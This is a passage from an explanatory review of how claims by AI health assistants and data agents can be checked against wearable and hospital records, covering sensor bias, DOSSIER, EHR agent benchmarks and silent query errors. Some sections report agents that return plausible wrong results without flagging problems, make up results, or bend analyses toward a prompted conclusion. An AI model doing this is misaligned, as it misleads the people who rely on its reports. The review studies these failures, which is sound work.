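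Explanations are even harder to check. If the assistant adds that a late workout on Wednesday raised the heart rate, a program can confirm the workout and its time, but not that it raised the heart rate. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) provides criteria for judging whether a model's explanation of an unusual event stays within the data the model received. According to the paper, earlier evaluations of health assistants mostly measured qualities such as helpfulness, readability and general correctness. An explanation can do well on all of these and still name a cause that the data don't support.

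The alternative is to give the assistant fewer chances to make mistakes. The coaching assistant in *Bloom* (2025) calls a prepared function instead of writing its own queries. The function fetches data from Apple's health records on the phone, and the assistant specifies only the measure, the date and whether to group the results by day, week or month. The developers found that models could not reliably do arithmetic with dates, so the function also accepts phrases such as "last week" and converts them to dates.

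A checker could use the same function to test simple claims, so that every claim about "last week" would cover the same days. But if the assistant and the checker both rely on the function, any mistake in it will affect both, so someone needs to test how it handles the start of the week, time zones and missing days. The function groups data by month unless the model specifies another grouping, and a checker can't use a monthly average to test a claim about every night. A fixed function also supports only the analyses its developers foresaw. It could supply the data for a claim about running speed after long nights of sleep, but something else would have to match the runs to the nights.

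### When the calculation is right and the watch is wrong

All the scores so far are based on the assumption that the stored values are correct. Lee and colleagues used real records, including device noise, but they calculated the reference answers from those same records, so a model that correctly averages inaccurate sleep estimates gets full marks.

Few of the values a wearable reports are direct measurements. A watch on the wrist senses movement and the light that returns from the skin as blood pulses beneath it, and software estimates the rest. The watch cannot directly measure the brain activity that distinguishes the stages of sleep. Measuring VO₂ max, the most oxygen the body can use during hard exercise, normally requires a laboratory test with a breathing mask, but a watch estimates it from ordinary activity. A stress score is even less direct, because the manufacturer also decides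 what counts as stress. Steps are easier to detect, though a watch can miss some when the hand is resting on a pram or shopping trolley.

The effect on a verdict depends on the type of error. For one night, write

recorded sleep = actual sleep + *b* + *e*

where *b* is a constant bias, such as a tendency to count lying still as sleep, and *e* is an error that varies randomly from night to night. Averaging over *n* nights divides the typical size of the random part by √*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Suppose that a watch overestimates sleep by 15 minutes and that its random errors have a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Over 14 nights, the random part of the average shrinks to about eight minutes, while the bias is still 15. If the recorded average is seven hours and five minutes, the best estimate of the actual average is six hours and 50 minutes. The checker would correctly find that the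 records support "you averaged at least seven hours", and the user would probably have slept less.

Device bias affects comparisons over time less. If the same watch overestimates sleep by 15 minutes every night, the bias cancels when a program subtracts last month's average from this month's. It may not cancel if the user buys a new watch or the manufacturer changes the software, since either can change the bias. A sudden step in a long record is therefore a reason to check whether the watch or its software changed on that date before confirming a claim about the user's health. Comparisons with other people need even more care, since their devices may have different biases. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation used mainly Fitbit data and that its results may not carry over to other devices.

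Calculation errors and measurement errors need different checks. Another program, a better model or a human reviewer can find a wrong filter or a missing day. But rechecking the same data cannot reveal a constant bias in the watch, so two independent programs that agree on seven hours and five minutes add no evidence that the watch is accurate. Detecting the bias requires comparing the watch with another instrument.

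A checker can still avoid claiming too much by wording its verdict as a statement about the records, such as "your watch recorded an average of seven hours and five minutes". If tests of the device have established a likely margin of error, the checker can also abstain when the result is within that margin of the threshold. With a threshold of seven hours and a margin of 20 minutes, it would abstain for a recorded average of seven hours and five minutes but give a verdict for one of seven and a half hours. The margin should be for the quantity in the claim, because the error in a two-week average is smaller than the error for one night.

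When the original signal is available, a checker can use it to recalculate the estimate. Feli (2025) describes an agent that calculates heart rate from the raw optical signal instead of accepting the device's stored figure. This lets a checker examine a suspicious reading, for example by looking for stretches where movement disturbed the signal. The recalculated figure is still an estimate, so it needs testing against an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. An assistant like the one in *Bloom* could not check a reading against the raw signal, because it receives only daily, weekly or monthly values.

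## Checking claims about patient records

A hospital record can hold thousands of readings, test results and doses for one patient, whereas a watch fills two small tables with plainly named columns. The record also often doesn't contain the words a physician would use. For example, a physician may say "vasopressor" (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) where the record lists norepinephrine. Zhang and colleagues built a checker called DOSSIER for this problem in 2024. Their work is also the fullest test so far of using generated code to check claims about patients, because most newer tests measure answers to questions.

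### One claim from wording to verdict

One of their examples is the claim that a patient had at least three diastolic readings below 60 after the first vasopressor. (The diastolic reading is the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure measurement.)

DOSSIER first finds the medical terms in the claim and looks up their codes in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a catalogue that gives each medical concept a single code for all its different wordings. Two taggers, one of them a language model, do this separately, and DOSSIER keeps every code that either returns. Here the useful codes are C0428883 for diastolic blood pressure and C0042397 for "vasoconstrictor agents", the catalogue's name for vasopressors.

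The entries in the patient's record have UMLS codes too, but norepinephrine's code differs from the code for the class of drugs. Zhang and colleagues connect the two with a *knowledge graph*, a large table of facts such as "norepinephrine is a vasoconstrictor agent". They took these facts mainly from a database built on abstracts of medical papers, and kept 7.3 million links, each with at least 15 references.

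Claude 2, a model from 2023, then wrote the query. Rearranged for readability, it is:

```sql
WITH first_dose AS (
  SELECT MIN(Input.t) AS first_t
  FROM Input
  JOIN Global_KG AS drug ON drug.Subject_CUI = Input.CUI
  WHERE drug.Predicate = 'ISA'
    AND drug.Object_CUI = 'C0042397'  -- vasoconstrictor agents
)
SELECT Vital.*
FROM Vital
JOIN Global_KG AS sign ON sign.Subject_CUI = Vital.CUI
CROSS JOIN first_dose
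WHERE sign.Predicate = 'ISA'
  AND sign.Object_CUI = 'C0428883'    -- diastolic blood pressure
  AND Vital.t > first_dose.first_t
  AND Vital.Value < 60;
```

The first part of the query finds the earliest dose of any drug that the graph lists as a vasoconstrictor. The second part returns every diastolic reading below 60 after that dose. If a patient received norepinephrine and later had diastolic readings of 58, 63, 55 and 52, the query would return three rows.

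With each query, the model also supplies a range for the number of rows and the verdict that applies within it. For this claim the range is three or more and the verdict is "true", so three rows support the claim. A number outside the range gives the opposite verdict, except that no rows at all always means "not enough information". That exception has odd effects:

| Claim about diastolic readings below 60 | No rows | One or two rows | Three or more rows |
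|---|---|---|---|
| There were at least three | Not enough information | False | True |
| There were at most two | Not enough information | True | False |
| There were none | Not enough information | False | False |

DOSSIER can never confirm that something did not happen because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, staff may have done things they didn't record. This rule is sensible for a drug the patient might have taken at home, but too cautious for blood pressure in intensive care, where 40 recorded diastolic readings, all above 60, are good evidence against a claim of three low ones. A second query that counted all the readings could distinguish this patient from one with no readings.

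### How the records stay out of the model

DOSSIER runs its queries locally and shows the model only the schema, the claim, the candidate codes and four worked examples, so a hospital could use a powerful model on another company's servers. The short prompts also keep the method cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it uses about 2,000 tokens per claim, whereas a record of 10,000 entries would take 50,000 or more.

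The claim itself still goes off-site, and a claim such as "Mrs Jones was given methadone last night" reveals a good deal even without the database. Someone therefore has to remove names and other identifying details first.

The model also can't look at the data and correct itself the way CEDAR's agent did when it found "USA" instead of "United States", so the codes have to match from the start. To prepare them, Zhang and colleagues took the 200 most frequent items in each of three tables, mapped them to UMLS automatically, and corrected the results by hand. This gave 348 concepts. They left out of the test any measurements and drugs without a valid code. A hospital that wanted to be able to check any claim would have to map far more items, including rare ones.

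### How often the verdicts were right

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues wrote 20 sentence templates and filled them at random with drugs, measurements and numbers. This gave 4,250 claims covering 100 intensive care admissions drawn at random from MIMIC-III, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They wrote a reference query for each template and ran it on the patient's record to get the correct verdict.

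They divided the claims into four groups, according to whether a claim needed one or two of the patient's tables and whether it needed the knowledge graph. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with Claude 2, for the full system and for versions without the UMLS codes, the graph or both:

| | One table | Two tables | One table and the graph | Two tables and the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
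| Full system | 84.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| Without the graph | 82.5% | 73.1% | 52.0% | 53.4% |
| Without the codes | 66.6% | 48.3% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| Without either | 79.3% | 82.6% | 50.2% | 55.0% |

The graph clearly helps with claims that need it. But for claims that need two tables and no graph, removing both additions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they filled many templates with names taken directly from the patient's tables. A plain text search finds those names, while a wrong code can mislead the model. Real claims would probably match the database's wording less often, so this result is weak evidence for dropping codes. It does suggest trying an exact match on the name before relying on a tagger.

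These scores look less impressive given that half of the claims had the label "not enough information", so a checker that always returned that verdict would score about 50%. Four small models that read the records directly scored lower, between 33% and 47% overall. A fifth baseline, an older text-to-SQL model, scored 55% while giving almost every claim the verdict "not enough information".

DOSSIER also returns "not enough information" when a query fails to run. That is the correct verdict for half the claims, so a crash on any of them counts as a correct answer. This hardly affects the full system with Claude 2, whose queries rarely failed, but it matters a lot for CodeLlama 13B, a small model with downloadable weights. Without the codes and the graph, 60% of CodeLlama's queries failed on the hardest claims, yet it scored 51.7%. If the crashes were spread evenly over the claims, about 31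 of those points came from failed queries.

For the hardest group, Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy by type of claim. The full system with Claude 2 was right on 97.6% of the claims that the record could not settle and on 50.8% of those that it could. Together with the other published figures, this implies roughly the following for every 1,000 such claims:

| | DOSSIER said true or false | DOSSIER abstained |
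|---|---|---|
| The record could settle the claim | 244 right, 30 wrong | 207 |
| The record could not settle it | 12 | 507 |

Most of the errors are therefore unnecessary abstentions, which take up a physician's time but don't mislead anyone. When the system gave a verdict, it was right 85% of the time, which is too low for a physician to skip looking at the rows.

The overall scores are least informative about how well a checker catches false claims. Only 10% of the claims in the test were false, so a checker could get all of them wrong and still score 90%. Under DOSSIER's rule, a claim such as "the patient received drug X" can be true or undecidable but never false, so false claims come only from counts and negations.

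The test is also narrower than its 4,250 claims suggest. When Zhang and colleagues removed three sentence templates that closely resembled the worked examples in the prompt, the score for one table and the graph rose from 68.9% to 82.4%. That group's low score was therefore largely due to those three templates, and a different set of 20 templates might have ranked the groups differently.

### Where the errors came from

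Zhang and colleagues examined 50 wrong verdicts from the full system:

| Cause | Errors out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The taggers missed a term | 17 |
| The query had a logical error | 11 |
| The model chose the wrong code from the list | 7 |
| UMLS had several codes for nearly the same thing | 5 |
| The claim was vague | 4 |
| The model wrote more than one query | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

In 29 of the 50 cases, the problem was finding the right code for a word. One claim said that a patient had received a product containing penicillin, but the taggers returned the code for an allergy to penicillin. The table of medications contains no allergies, so a search for that code finds nothing. In another case, the model chose the code for amylase as a substance when the claim was about the laboratory test for it.

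In one logical error, the claim was about heart rates below 142 since the last dose of propofol, an anaesthetic, but the query looked for rates of 142 or more. A physician could catch this error by seeing that readings of 150 don't support the claim. The penicillin error is harder to catch because it leaves no rows to look at.

Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 claims that the system had correctly marked as true or false, and in all 100 the rows supported the verdict. Correct verdicts that the rows don't support are therefore rare, probably no more than about 3% of all correct verdicts. The check did not cover wrong verdicts, where the rows may look just as convincing.

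Accuracy also depended on wording. The full system's score fell from 79.4% to 73.8% on 500 claims that Claude 2 had rephrased in the language of intensive-care staff. Some of that drop may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. But Claude 2 was also processing text it had written itself, and a clinician's abbreviations could be harder.

### Agents on patient records since 2025

Newer systems let an agent look at the record and revise its queries. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 2,931 questions about single patients. The records follow FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data that stores a record as thousands of small linked documents instead of flat tables. A patient's record in this format averages about three million tokens, so the agent has to fetch the parts it needs.

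The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini and could fetch data repeatedly and analyse it in Python, answered 50% of the questions correctly. Without Python, it scored 20%. That is slightly less than an agent would score by always answering that no matching record exists, which is correct for about 24% of the questions.

Many of the errors again came from looking for the right thing under the wrong name:

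- Asked how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening), the agent searched the procedures and answered 0. The 68 entries were among the observations.
- Asked about breathing rate, the agent searched for the international code, but the hospital used a code of its own.
- Asked how often a patient had been prescribed famotidine, a stomach drug, the agent answered 0 instead of 1. The prescription linked to a separate document that held the drug's name, and the agent's code didn't follow the link.

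A claim checker that made these mistakes would reject true claims.

Verily, the health company that helped build the benchmark, later raised its own agent's score to 80%. Lee and Bach (2025), in *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench*, describe an automated process that adjusts the agent in response to its failures on the benchmark. They validated the result on several splits of the questions. But all the questions come from 80 templates and about 100 patients, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of questions.

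Stronger models do well on questions about single patients even in much larger databases. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the full MIMIC-IV database, the successor to MIMIC-III, with 365,000 patients and more than 500 million records. GPT-5.4 averaged about 85% across six topics on questions about one patient, but only 45% on questions about groups of patients. In a group question, a small mistake about who belongs to the group changes the total.

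Finding codes remained a problem, causing 29% of failures for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and 32% for GPT-4.1. In one case, an agent looked up the diagnosis codes for ileus (a blocked or inactive bowel) and found codes from both the old and new versions of the international list. It then searched for only some of the new codes and missed most of the patients.

Some of these failures are debatable. One question asked for patients with a prescription for acetaminophen. The reference query matched only that exact entry, while the agent also matched longer drug names containing the word. A clinician might well prefer the agent's interpretation, although the agent also made the mistake of using too many diagnosis codes.

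These agents read what their queries return, so they lose DOSSIER's protection unless the model runs inside the hospital. Running it there is becoming practical. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a hospital's own server, on tasks over MIMIC-IV. Its score on answerable questions rose from 12% to 70%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. On *EHR-Complex*, however, a version trained with a different algorithm improved only from 6.8% to 9.0%.

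### Questions the record cannot answer

The main purpose of *EHR-RobustGym* is to test whether agents notice missing evidence. It pairs each answerable question with one that the record cannot answer because a single condition fails. For example, an agent has to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded 6.0. If the only dose came an hour before that result, the agent should abstain. Seven large models averaged 62.2% on the answerable questions and 37.9% on the others:

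| Model | Answerable | Not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

Here an abstention counts only if the agent's queries have shown which condition fails. GPT-4.1 abstained on 80.6% of the unanswerable questions but scored only 28.5%, because most of its abstentions lacked that evidence. Under the same rule, DOSSIER's test would not have given credit for crashes.

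A second model can review a query before it runs. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested this on 4,200 question-query pairs, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most set-ups, the reviewer kept at least 95% of the correct queries. It repaired about half of the wrong ones and recognised at most 39% of the ambiguous questions. For a question about patients with "sufficient data", for instance, the reviewer often approved a query that ran but did not account for the word "sufficient".

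Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, instead trained two small classifiers to decide whether to release an agent's answer. The classifiers read the question and the agent's reasoning, queries and results. Song and colleagues scored the outcome with a measure from earlier work on patient records, which gives 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for an unnecessary abstention, and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, releasing it earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. For an answerable question, this is better than abstaining when

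*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (λ = 1), and 90% if the penalty is nine times the reward.

GPT-4o on its own answered 84% of the questions, and 46% of its answers were wrong. With the classifiers at λ = 1, it answered 55%, and 31% of those answers were wrong. For every 100 questions, the classifiers withheld about 22 wrong answers and seven right ones. At λ = 9 they withheld almost everything, because only three of the 2,101 test questions had an estimate above 90%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one would have more answers worth releasing. But its mistakes were harder to detect than those of the two weakest models in the test, so this method may become less effective as agents improve.

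### Where the questions come from

The most realistic questions in these tests originate from EHRSQL, a collection based on what more than 200 hospital staff wanted to know. According to the *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), a later version included many expressions of time, along with questions that a system should decline.

| Test | Source of the questions or claims |
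|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The researchers' own templates, some identical to EHRSQL's |
| *FHIR-AgentBench* | EHRSQL |
| Song and colleagues | EHRSQL |
| *SCARE* | EHRSQL's templates and an older synthetic set; GPT-4o drafted most of the ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and people checked them |
| *EHR-Complex* | Programs, with rewording by a language model |
| *EHR-RobustGym* | Programs modelled on clinicians' needs, with rewording by a language model |

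Claude 2, using the UMLS codes without the graph, was right on 95.7% of claims from the templates that DOSSIER's test shares with EHRSQL. These claims are simple and need only one table, so a 2023 model could already handle the easy part of what clinicians ask.

Even the questions from hospital staff have gone through templates, and many use the database's own labels, such as "ostomy (output)", which few nurses would use in a question. A checker in daily use would meet more abbreviations and half-finished phrases, which would lead to more of the coding errors that caused most of DOSSIER's mistakes. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) tests agents on vague questions and on words that differ from the database entries, but a language model plays the clinician.

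## Programs that run without error and give the wrong answer

More than half of the DOSSIER mistakes that Zhang and colleagues examined came from finding the wrong code for a medical term. A query with the wrong code still runs, so the physician gets no warning that it searched for something else. A crash is easier to handle because it produces an error message instead of a verdict, and someone can repair the program or report that the claim is untested. A silent error produces a number, often to two decimal places, along with a query that seems to support it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, point out that such failures look like normal completions, and that the person who reads the answer often can't reconstruct the query. Other calculations and decisions may depend on the number before anyone checks it again.

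### One claim and five programs

Suppose the health app tells its user, "You averaged at least seven hours of sleep over the last 14 nights." The watch recorded only 11 of those nights, with a mean of 432 minutes asleep. All five of these programs run without an error:

| What the program does | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the three missing nights | 4,752 ÷ 11 minutes | 7.20 hours | Supported |
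| Counts the missing nights as zero | 4,752 ÷ 14 minutes | 5.66 hours | Contradicted |
| Takes the last 14 recorded rows, which adds three older nights of 360 minutes | (4,752 + 1,080) ÷ 14 minutes | 6.94 hours | Contradicted |
| Uses time in bed, which averages 465 minutes | 465 ÷ 60 | 7.75 hours | Supported |
| Requires at least 12 recorded nights | 11 is less than 12 | – | Not enough information |

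Counting a missing night as zero is plainly wrong, since it treats a night when the watch was on its charger as a night without sleep. The third program makes a less obvious mistake. Its 14 rows go back at least 17 nights, so it tests a different period from the one in the claim.

The time-in-bed program reaches the same verdict as the first one, so a test that compared only verdicts would not distinguish them. But time in bed is 33 minutes longer than time asleep here. If that gap stayed the same, the program would wrongly support the claim in any fortnight when the user averaged between 6 hours 27 minutes and 7 hours of sleep.

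The first program correctly describes the recorded nights, but the claim is about all 14. The full average reaches seven hours only if the three missing nights averaged at least about 6 hours 16 minutes. That is likely if they were ordinary nights, but less likely if the user forgot the watch because of a late party or a night flight. The last program therefore gives the safest verdict, although its limit of 12 nights is a judgement that someone should make before seeing the result. The checker can still report that the watch recorded 11 nights with an average of 7.2 hours.

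### Types of silent error and their signs

Most silent errors leave some trace in the query or in the rows it used, even when the final number looks normal.

| Error | Example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Time in bed instead of time asleep | The column's definition doesn't match the claim |
| Wrong window or time zone | The program leaves out the last day | The first and last dates differ from those in the claim |
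| Rows duplicated by a join | A day with two workouts counts twice | The table has more rows after the join than before |
| Missing values | A missing night becomes zero | There are fewer values than nights, or zeros that make no sense |
| Wrong units | The program compares 432 minutes with 7 | The result is off by a factor such as 60 or 1,000 |
| Filter that matches nothing | The program searches for "United States" where the table has "USA" | A count is zero, or a filter removes every row |
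| Wrong test or definition | The program averages weekly averages | Often none in the output, so someone has to compare the method with the claim |

Dates cause trouble in several ways. The condition `BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29'` covers seven days if the column holds dates. If it holds dates with times, many databases read the second limit as midnight at the start of 29 November, and the query misses almost all of that day. A system that stores times in UTC records a night that ends at 7 a.m. in Auckland under the previous date. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query for courses that started after 1 January 2023. The query uses the date '01/01/23', but the database writes dates as '2023-01-01'. If the column holds text, every course passes this filter, because its year begins with "1" or "2", and both sort after "0".

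A join can both duplicate and lose rows. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes a customer with three order lines and four shipments. A query that joins both tables on the customer alone pairs every order line with every shipment, which makes 12 rows. It then counts each order line's revenue four times and each shipment's units three times, but still returns one row per customer. If the user in the step-count example worked out on Monday, on Thursday and twice on Saturday, joining the seven days of step counts to the workout table leaves four rows. Four days disappear, Saturday counts twice, and the average rises from 8,653 steps to 10,475.

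BIRD's official scoring discards duplicate rows before comparing a result with the reference, so many published scores don't reflect this kind of error. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) rescored published queries from one system running on three open models. When duplicates counted, the share of correct queries fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points. The paper's own tool flags a result if at least 80% of its rows repeat earlier ones. This check and the tool's automatic repairs together closed about 30% of the gap.

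Checking the final result for repeated rows wouldn't work on most claims, because that result is a single average or total. The program has to count the rows before and after the join instead. Removing duplicates automatically is also risky. Three nights of 420, 420 and 450 minutes average 430, but a query that keeps only distinct values averages 420 and 450 and returns 435.

Filters that match nothing are fairly easy to catch if someone looks at the row count. *DataSage* (2025) gives the example of a program that joins sales to a marketing campaign by date. One table stores its dates as text and the other as a date type, so the join returns no rows. A careless summary could then report that the campaign had no sales. A filter that misses only some of the records is harder to notice, because the result isn't empty.

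Wrong units can make a test meaningless. For example, a program might check whether someone sleeps at least seven hours a night by comparing 432, their sleep in minutes, with 7. The same test would support the claim for anyone who sleeps at least seven minutes.

Checking the rows a program used may not reveal that it used a wrong definition. Suppose the user's 11 recorded nights include all seven from the first week, averaging 470 minutes, and four from the second, averaging 365.5. A program that averages the two weekly averages gets 6.96 hours, which contradicts the claim, while one that averages all 11 nights still gets 7.20. Both programs use the right column, dates and rows.

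Statistical tests offer more room for such mistakes. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents re-analyse ten published studies. One agent labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but the real effect had leaked into its data. Both programs would have produced plausible numbers if another agent hadn't found the mistakes in the code.

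### How often silent errors occur

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of these failures. It tested DS-STAR, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that repeatedly checks its own plan and results, on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three benchmarks. In 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. That is 38% of all tasks. The agent delivered nothing on another 8%. The count leaves out answers that earned partial credit, so it may be too low.

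A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yan and colleagues counted silent errors only for DeepSeek, but they also ran DS-STAR with GPT-5.6 Luna on one of the three benchmarks. DS-STAR's score rose only from 0.484 to 0.530.

Crashes were already a small part of the problem when older models wrote database queries. Liu and colleagues examined 667 wrong queries that CodeS, a model built for SQL, had written for the BIRD benchmark. Only nine broke the rules of SQL or referred to something that didn't exist. The other 658 were valid queries that failed to express the question.

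*CODA-BENCH* (2026) compares the failures of GPT-5.5 and a weaker model, Kimi-K2.6, on tasks where the agent must first find the right files. Faulty analysis logic caused 44.0% of GPT-5.5's failures and 34.7% of Kimi-K2.6's. More of Kimi-K2.6's failures came from not finding the data or from code that crashed. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore be harder to notice, even if there are fewer of them.

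In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in data they had deliberately made messy. They spread each dataset over several databases, wrote the same identifier in different ways, and hid some values in free text. Their agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best one answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on a single try. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and few came from choosing the wrong data. The scoring was generous because it accepted any response that contained the right answer, even alongside wrong information.

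Other scoring methods are too strict. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) examines 930 queries that the usual scoring marked as wrong, and attributes 627 errors to extra columns beside the expected data. A user could ignore an extra column. The reference answers can also be wrong. Using GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues found 106 faulty reference queries in BIRD's development set, or 6.9% of it. Ma and colleagues cite an error rate of 52.8% for a smaller version of BIRD. Some apparent silent errors are therefore correct answers that disagree with a wrong reference.

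Wrong programs can also give right answers, and these cases usually go uncounted. Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from the smaller BIRD set. Of its queries, 84 ran, but 64 of those returned a wrong result. Of the 20 right answers, 11 came from queries that failed a comparison with the reference computation. For example, a query can leave out a filter and still return the right number because the filter would not have excluded any current record. The answer may become wrong as soon as someone adds a record that the filter would exclude.

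Those percentages are probably too pessimistic. A score of 20% is far below what much smaller models have achieved on BIRD in other tests, and a query that differs from the reference may be a valid alternative. But the problem does affect claim checking, where a test that compares only verdicts will give full credit to the program that uses time in bed.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents did open-ended statistical work, testing one hypothesis on each of three datasets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the results. It read each run's full record, including code and intermediate output, and rejected runs in which the agent had made up results, measured the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty. Among runs with neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% of those by Qwen3 235B, and 29% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3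 Coder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, but it was auditing its own runs and may have missed some of its mistakes.

### When valid analyses disagree

Two programs can disagree without either being wrong. Before they re-analysed published studies, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked six questions about the market, including how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose. A checker would support the claim "trading in this fund has grown" if it measured dollars and contradict it if it counted shares.

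That choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume answers. Agents that used the same measure got almost the same number, so the disagreement didn't come from careless coding. On questions with a less ambiguous measure, even agents from different companies agreed. The Claude agents and a group of OpenAI agents both found that the quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, had shrunk by 6.2% a year.

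But agreement between agents doesn't show that a choice is right. Of the 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who used only the OpenAI agents would have seen near-unanimous evidence of a decline. All 150 Claude agents also fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

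Discussion among the agents didn't bring them to agreement either. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% changed their measure, but the answers remained as spread out as before. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. On the volume question, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

Instructions can push the results in a chosen direction. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents a sceptical prompt and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported it differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two prompts, depending on the dataset. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking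 Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of belief. Agents given personas with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology.

Even without such pressure, one run is a weak basis for judging an open-ended claim. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) covers six models and reports that output differed between runs with identical settings. It recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers.

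A checker can run the analysis with each reasonable choice, just as it can test each reading of an ambiguous claim. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies, and had a separate agent reject invalid options before anyone saw a result. For the studies' main results, the share of the remaining analyses that supported the published conclusion ranged from 0% to 78%. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another definition. Readers can then focus on which definition is better.

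Such a list is never complete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside their checklist, and that one unlisted choice could change the conclusion. The problem is much smaller for the sleep claim. Once someone has specified the column, the dates and the treatment of missing nights, two correct programs should return the same number, so if the results differ, one program has a mistake.

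### When the data are wrong

A correct program will confirm a false claim if the data contain the same error. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, draws on earlier work that distinguishes errors of category, value and relation from outdated data. All four can fit the schema and pass through a query without an error message.

Sensors produce some of these errors. If a user's resting heart rate averages 58.5 beats per minute, a single false reading of 220 raises the 14-day mean to about 70. A claim that the heart rate has gone up would then pass the check. The median would hardly move, so a large gap between the mean and the median is a reason to look at the individual values.

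An export can be incomplete because the software stopped at a maximum number of rows or because the watch hadn't yet sent its latest data. Signs of this include a round number of rows, such as exactly 10,000, and a last date before the end of the claimed period.

Late corrections can also add rows to a table. Some systems keep every version of a record, and *Pipeline Denotational Design* warns that an agent that doesn't account for this will count a revised record more than once. Suppose the user corrects the bedtime for one night and the app keeps both versions. The table now has 12 rows for 11 nights, and a program that counts rows instead of nights will wrongly treat the data as sufficient.

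The claimant may also control the records. If the health app filled the three missing nights with estimates of 430 minutes, the average over 14 nights would be 7.19 hours. The claim would pass, and the data would satisfy the rule that requires 12 nights. Three identical values might reveal that they were estimates, but the app could vary them.

One defence is to take a fingerprint of the data, a short value that software calculates from every row and that changes if any row changes. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) warns that a fingerprint that treats the table as a set misses duplicated rows, because a set contains each row only once. Its method adds together the fingerprints of the individual rows, so a second copy changes the total. The fingerprint has to come from someone other than the claimant, and it has to be taken before any change it is meant to detect. Even then, it can show only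 that nobody has altered the sleep table since Monday, when the table may already have been wrong.

Models often miss faulty data even when they know to look for it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, took clean tables and added faults to at most a tenth of the rows, choosing faults that would spoil a simple calculation. The instructions told the models to watch for all five types. With access to Python, three of the models gave the right answer this often:

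| Fault in the table | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Missing values | 37.7% | 73.6% | 50.9% |
| Bad values, such as −1 or 9999 | 41.5% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Implausible extremes | 60.4% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Mixed formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Contradictions, such as an end time before the start | 30.4% | 44.6% | 41.1% |

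These models date from early 2025 and their successors may do better, but o4-mini made no mistakes on clean tables and failed on more than half of those with contradictions. Gu and colleagues found that models with code tended to apply standard routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. That works when the row should be dropped, but not when the model should recover the value from other columns, for instance by calculating a missing body mass index from height and weight. o4-mini scored 67.6% on the first kind of fault and 44.8% on the second.

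### Testing the data before the claim

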